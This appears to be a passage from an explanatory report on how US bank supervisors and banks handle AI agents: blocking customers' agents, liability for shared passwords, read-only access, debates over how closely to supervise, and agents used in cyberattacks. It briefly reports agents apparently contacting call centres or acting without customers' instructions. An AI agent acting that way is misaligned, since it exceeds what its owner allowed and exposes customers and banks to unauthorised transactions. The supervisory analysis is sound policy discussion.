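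None of this helps much when the agent belongs to a customer, because the customer chooses it, another company runs it, and the bank cannot test it or see its instructions. The OCC says a bank's resilience plans may address outside agents that interact through bank channels. An examiner can ask whether the bank has such a plan, but the examiner's authority over the bank does not extend to the company that made the agent.

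### Banks close their doors to outside agents

Large banks had begun blocking customers' agents before the OCC published its framework. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, set out the bank's position on 13 October, when it discussed its third-quarter results (Faridi, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*, 2026). Dimon said that letting in any outside agent would be "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", according to *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026).

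Nine days later, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026), an article for Axios, that Morgan Stanley was blocking outside agents and that Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. In most cases a customer had given an agent their login and password, which most banks' terms forbid. Sources also described agents contacting call centres or appearing to act without the customer's instructions. Banks were rewriting their terms of service and planning how to secure or restore customers' access after a serious incident.

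The evidence that agents act on their own is thin and comes from unnamed people. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Richard Wurster, the chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, gets a daily count of the agents the firm blocks and said that "it's not many". But that count may miss agents that log in with the right password and behave like their owners, and Mills's sources said that many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions.

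Sharing a password also makes it less clear who pays. Dunya News cites a banking industry source as saying that a transaction cannot be deemed unauthorised if the customer shared the credentials. That broadly matches Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic transfers. If a customer gives someone the means to use an account, that person's transfers generally do not count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. But the regulation refers to a "person", and a court might have to decide what happens when the customer gave the password to software that then did something nobody asked for.

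Mills found that most banks have allowed read-only access for outside agents or are moving towards it. An agent with this access can see a customer's balance and past payments but cannot move money. Banks already have this arrangement with budgeting apps such as Quicken. Under the OCC's factors, read-only access removes the permission that matters most, and nothing the agent does in the account needs reversing. It still exposes financial records to another company, so the data and privacy questions remain.

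Bank executives told Mills that customers will want to use agents and that banks will have to find a middle ground. For now, a bank that blocks agents has less to explain to its examiner than one that admits them, which must explain how it recognises each agent, checks its authority and stops it. Mills attributes banks' restrictions on agents to their own worries rather than to pressure from supervisors, but examiners' questions could make those restrictions harder to relax.

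### How closely to supervise them

Officials disagree about how much attention examiners should give AI agents. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve wants examiners to concentrate on material risks. In her speech *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, published on 1 May 2026, she said supervisors need to know whether a bank uses AI for material tasks, how widely employees can use it and whether it directly affects customers. Two months later, according to Campbell, she argued for lighter supervision of low-risk uses.

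Her questions would lead an examiner to much the same conclusions as the OCC's factors. Thousands of employees may use the drafting model at the $60 billion bank, but it does not decide anything about customers, so examining it is probably a waste of time. Small banks have the most to gain from this approach because, as Bowman noted, they have fewer resources than large ones and still need to offer new technology. Its weakness is that a use can stop being low-risk between examinations. If the bank lets the drafting model send its own emails, for example, somebody has to notice the change and tell the examiner.

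Bowman also said that supervisors had expanded the earlier model risk guidance "beyond its original purpose" and applied it "in unintended ways". This was part of her reason for excluding generative AI and agents from the new version. Her account is stronger evidence that guidance becomes a de facto requirement than bankers' complaints are, because she was describing the conduct of supervisors, including those she now leads. She wants other governance practices to cover agents instead, including the guidance on outside vendors, which she called vague and said the Federal Reserve was working to simplify.

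Harker thinks examiners already have tools to assess AI agents. Officials from four federal agencies took a similar position on their legal powers at a symposium in January 2024, well before agents were common. They said that they could already regulate AI and that banks were responsible for the technology even when a contractor supplied it (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Martin Gruenberg, then chairman of the FDIC, warned Congress to consider how new laws might affect the agencies' existing powers.

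The case for existing tools is strong when the agent belongs to the bank. Examiners were asking about shutdown controls, data access and vendors by June, five months before the OCC's framework, and needed no new law. There is also a practical argument for broad principles. Reuters' sources thought AI was changing much faster than agencies could write rules, so detailed guidance might soon be out of date. But the legal power to ask about an agent doesn't give examiners the skill to judge the answer, and traditional tools give them little help with a model that has recently changed.

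The state attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September want legislators to act. Legislation would have a clear advantage over supervision because Congress can impose duties on the companies that supply agents to consumers. Bank supervisors can examine many of the firms that serve a bank under contract, but a customer's agent does not work for the bank. Congress could require such agents to identify themselves, so that a bank would not have to infer from mouse movements whether a customer was present. The drawback that Reuters' sources raised about guidance would be worse with a statute, which takes longer to pass and amend.

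Supervisors have meanwhile paid more attention to AI without waiting for Congress. On 13 October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Federal Reserve and two other top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI models. Their questions included whether a bank used Chinese technology or had agents in its cyber defences, and whether it could control increasingly autonomous systems. Some of the report's six unnamed sources feared that rogue agents or cyberattacks could threaten financial stability.

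Those questions go further than the ones examiners were asking in June. Lighter supervision is especially awkward for agents used in cyber defence. A defensive agent needs wide permissions to be useful and may have to act before a person can approve anything, so it would rank as high-risk on autonomy and permissions. But a bank that refuses to use one may be slower to stop an attacker who uses agents. Anand and colleagues cite an attack on South Korean banks in which, according to the security company CrowdStrike, a person in China probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code.

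European supervisors, including the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. Banks need such plans whether an agent or a person caused the damage, and examiners can test them without understanding the model involved.
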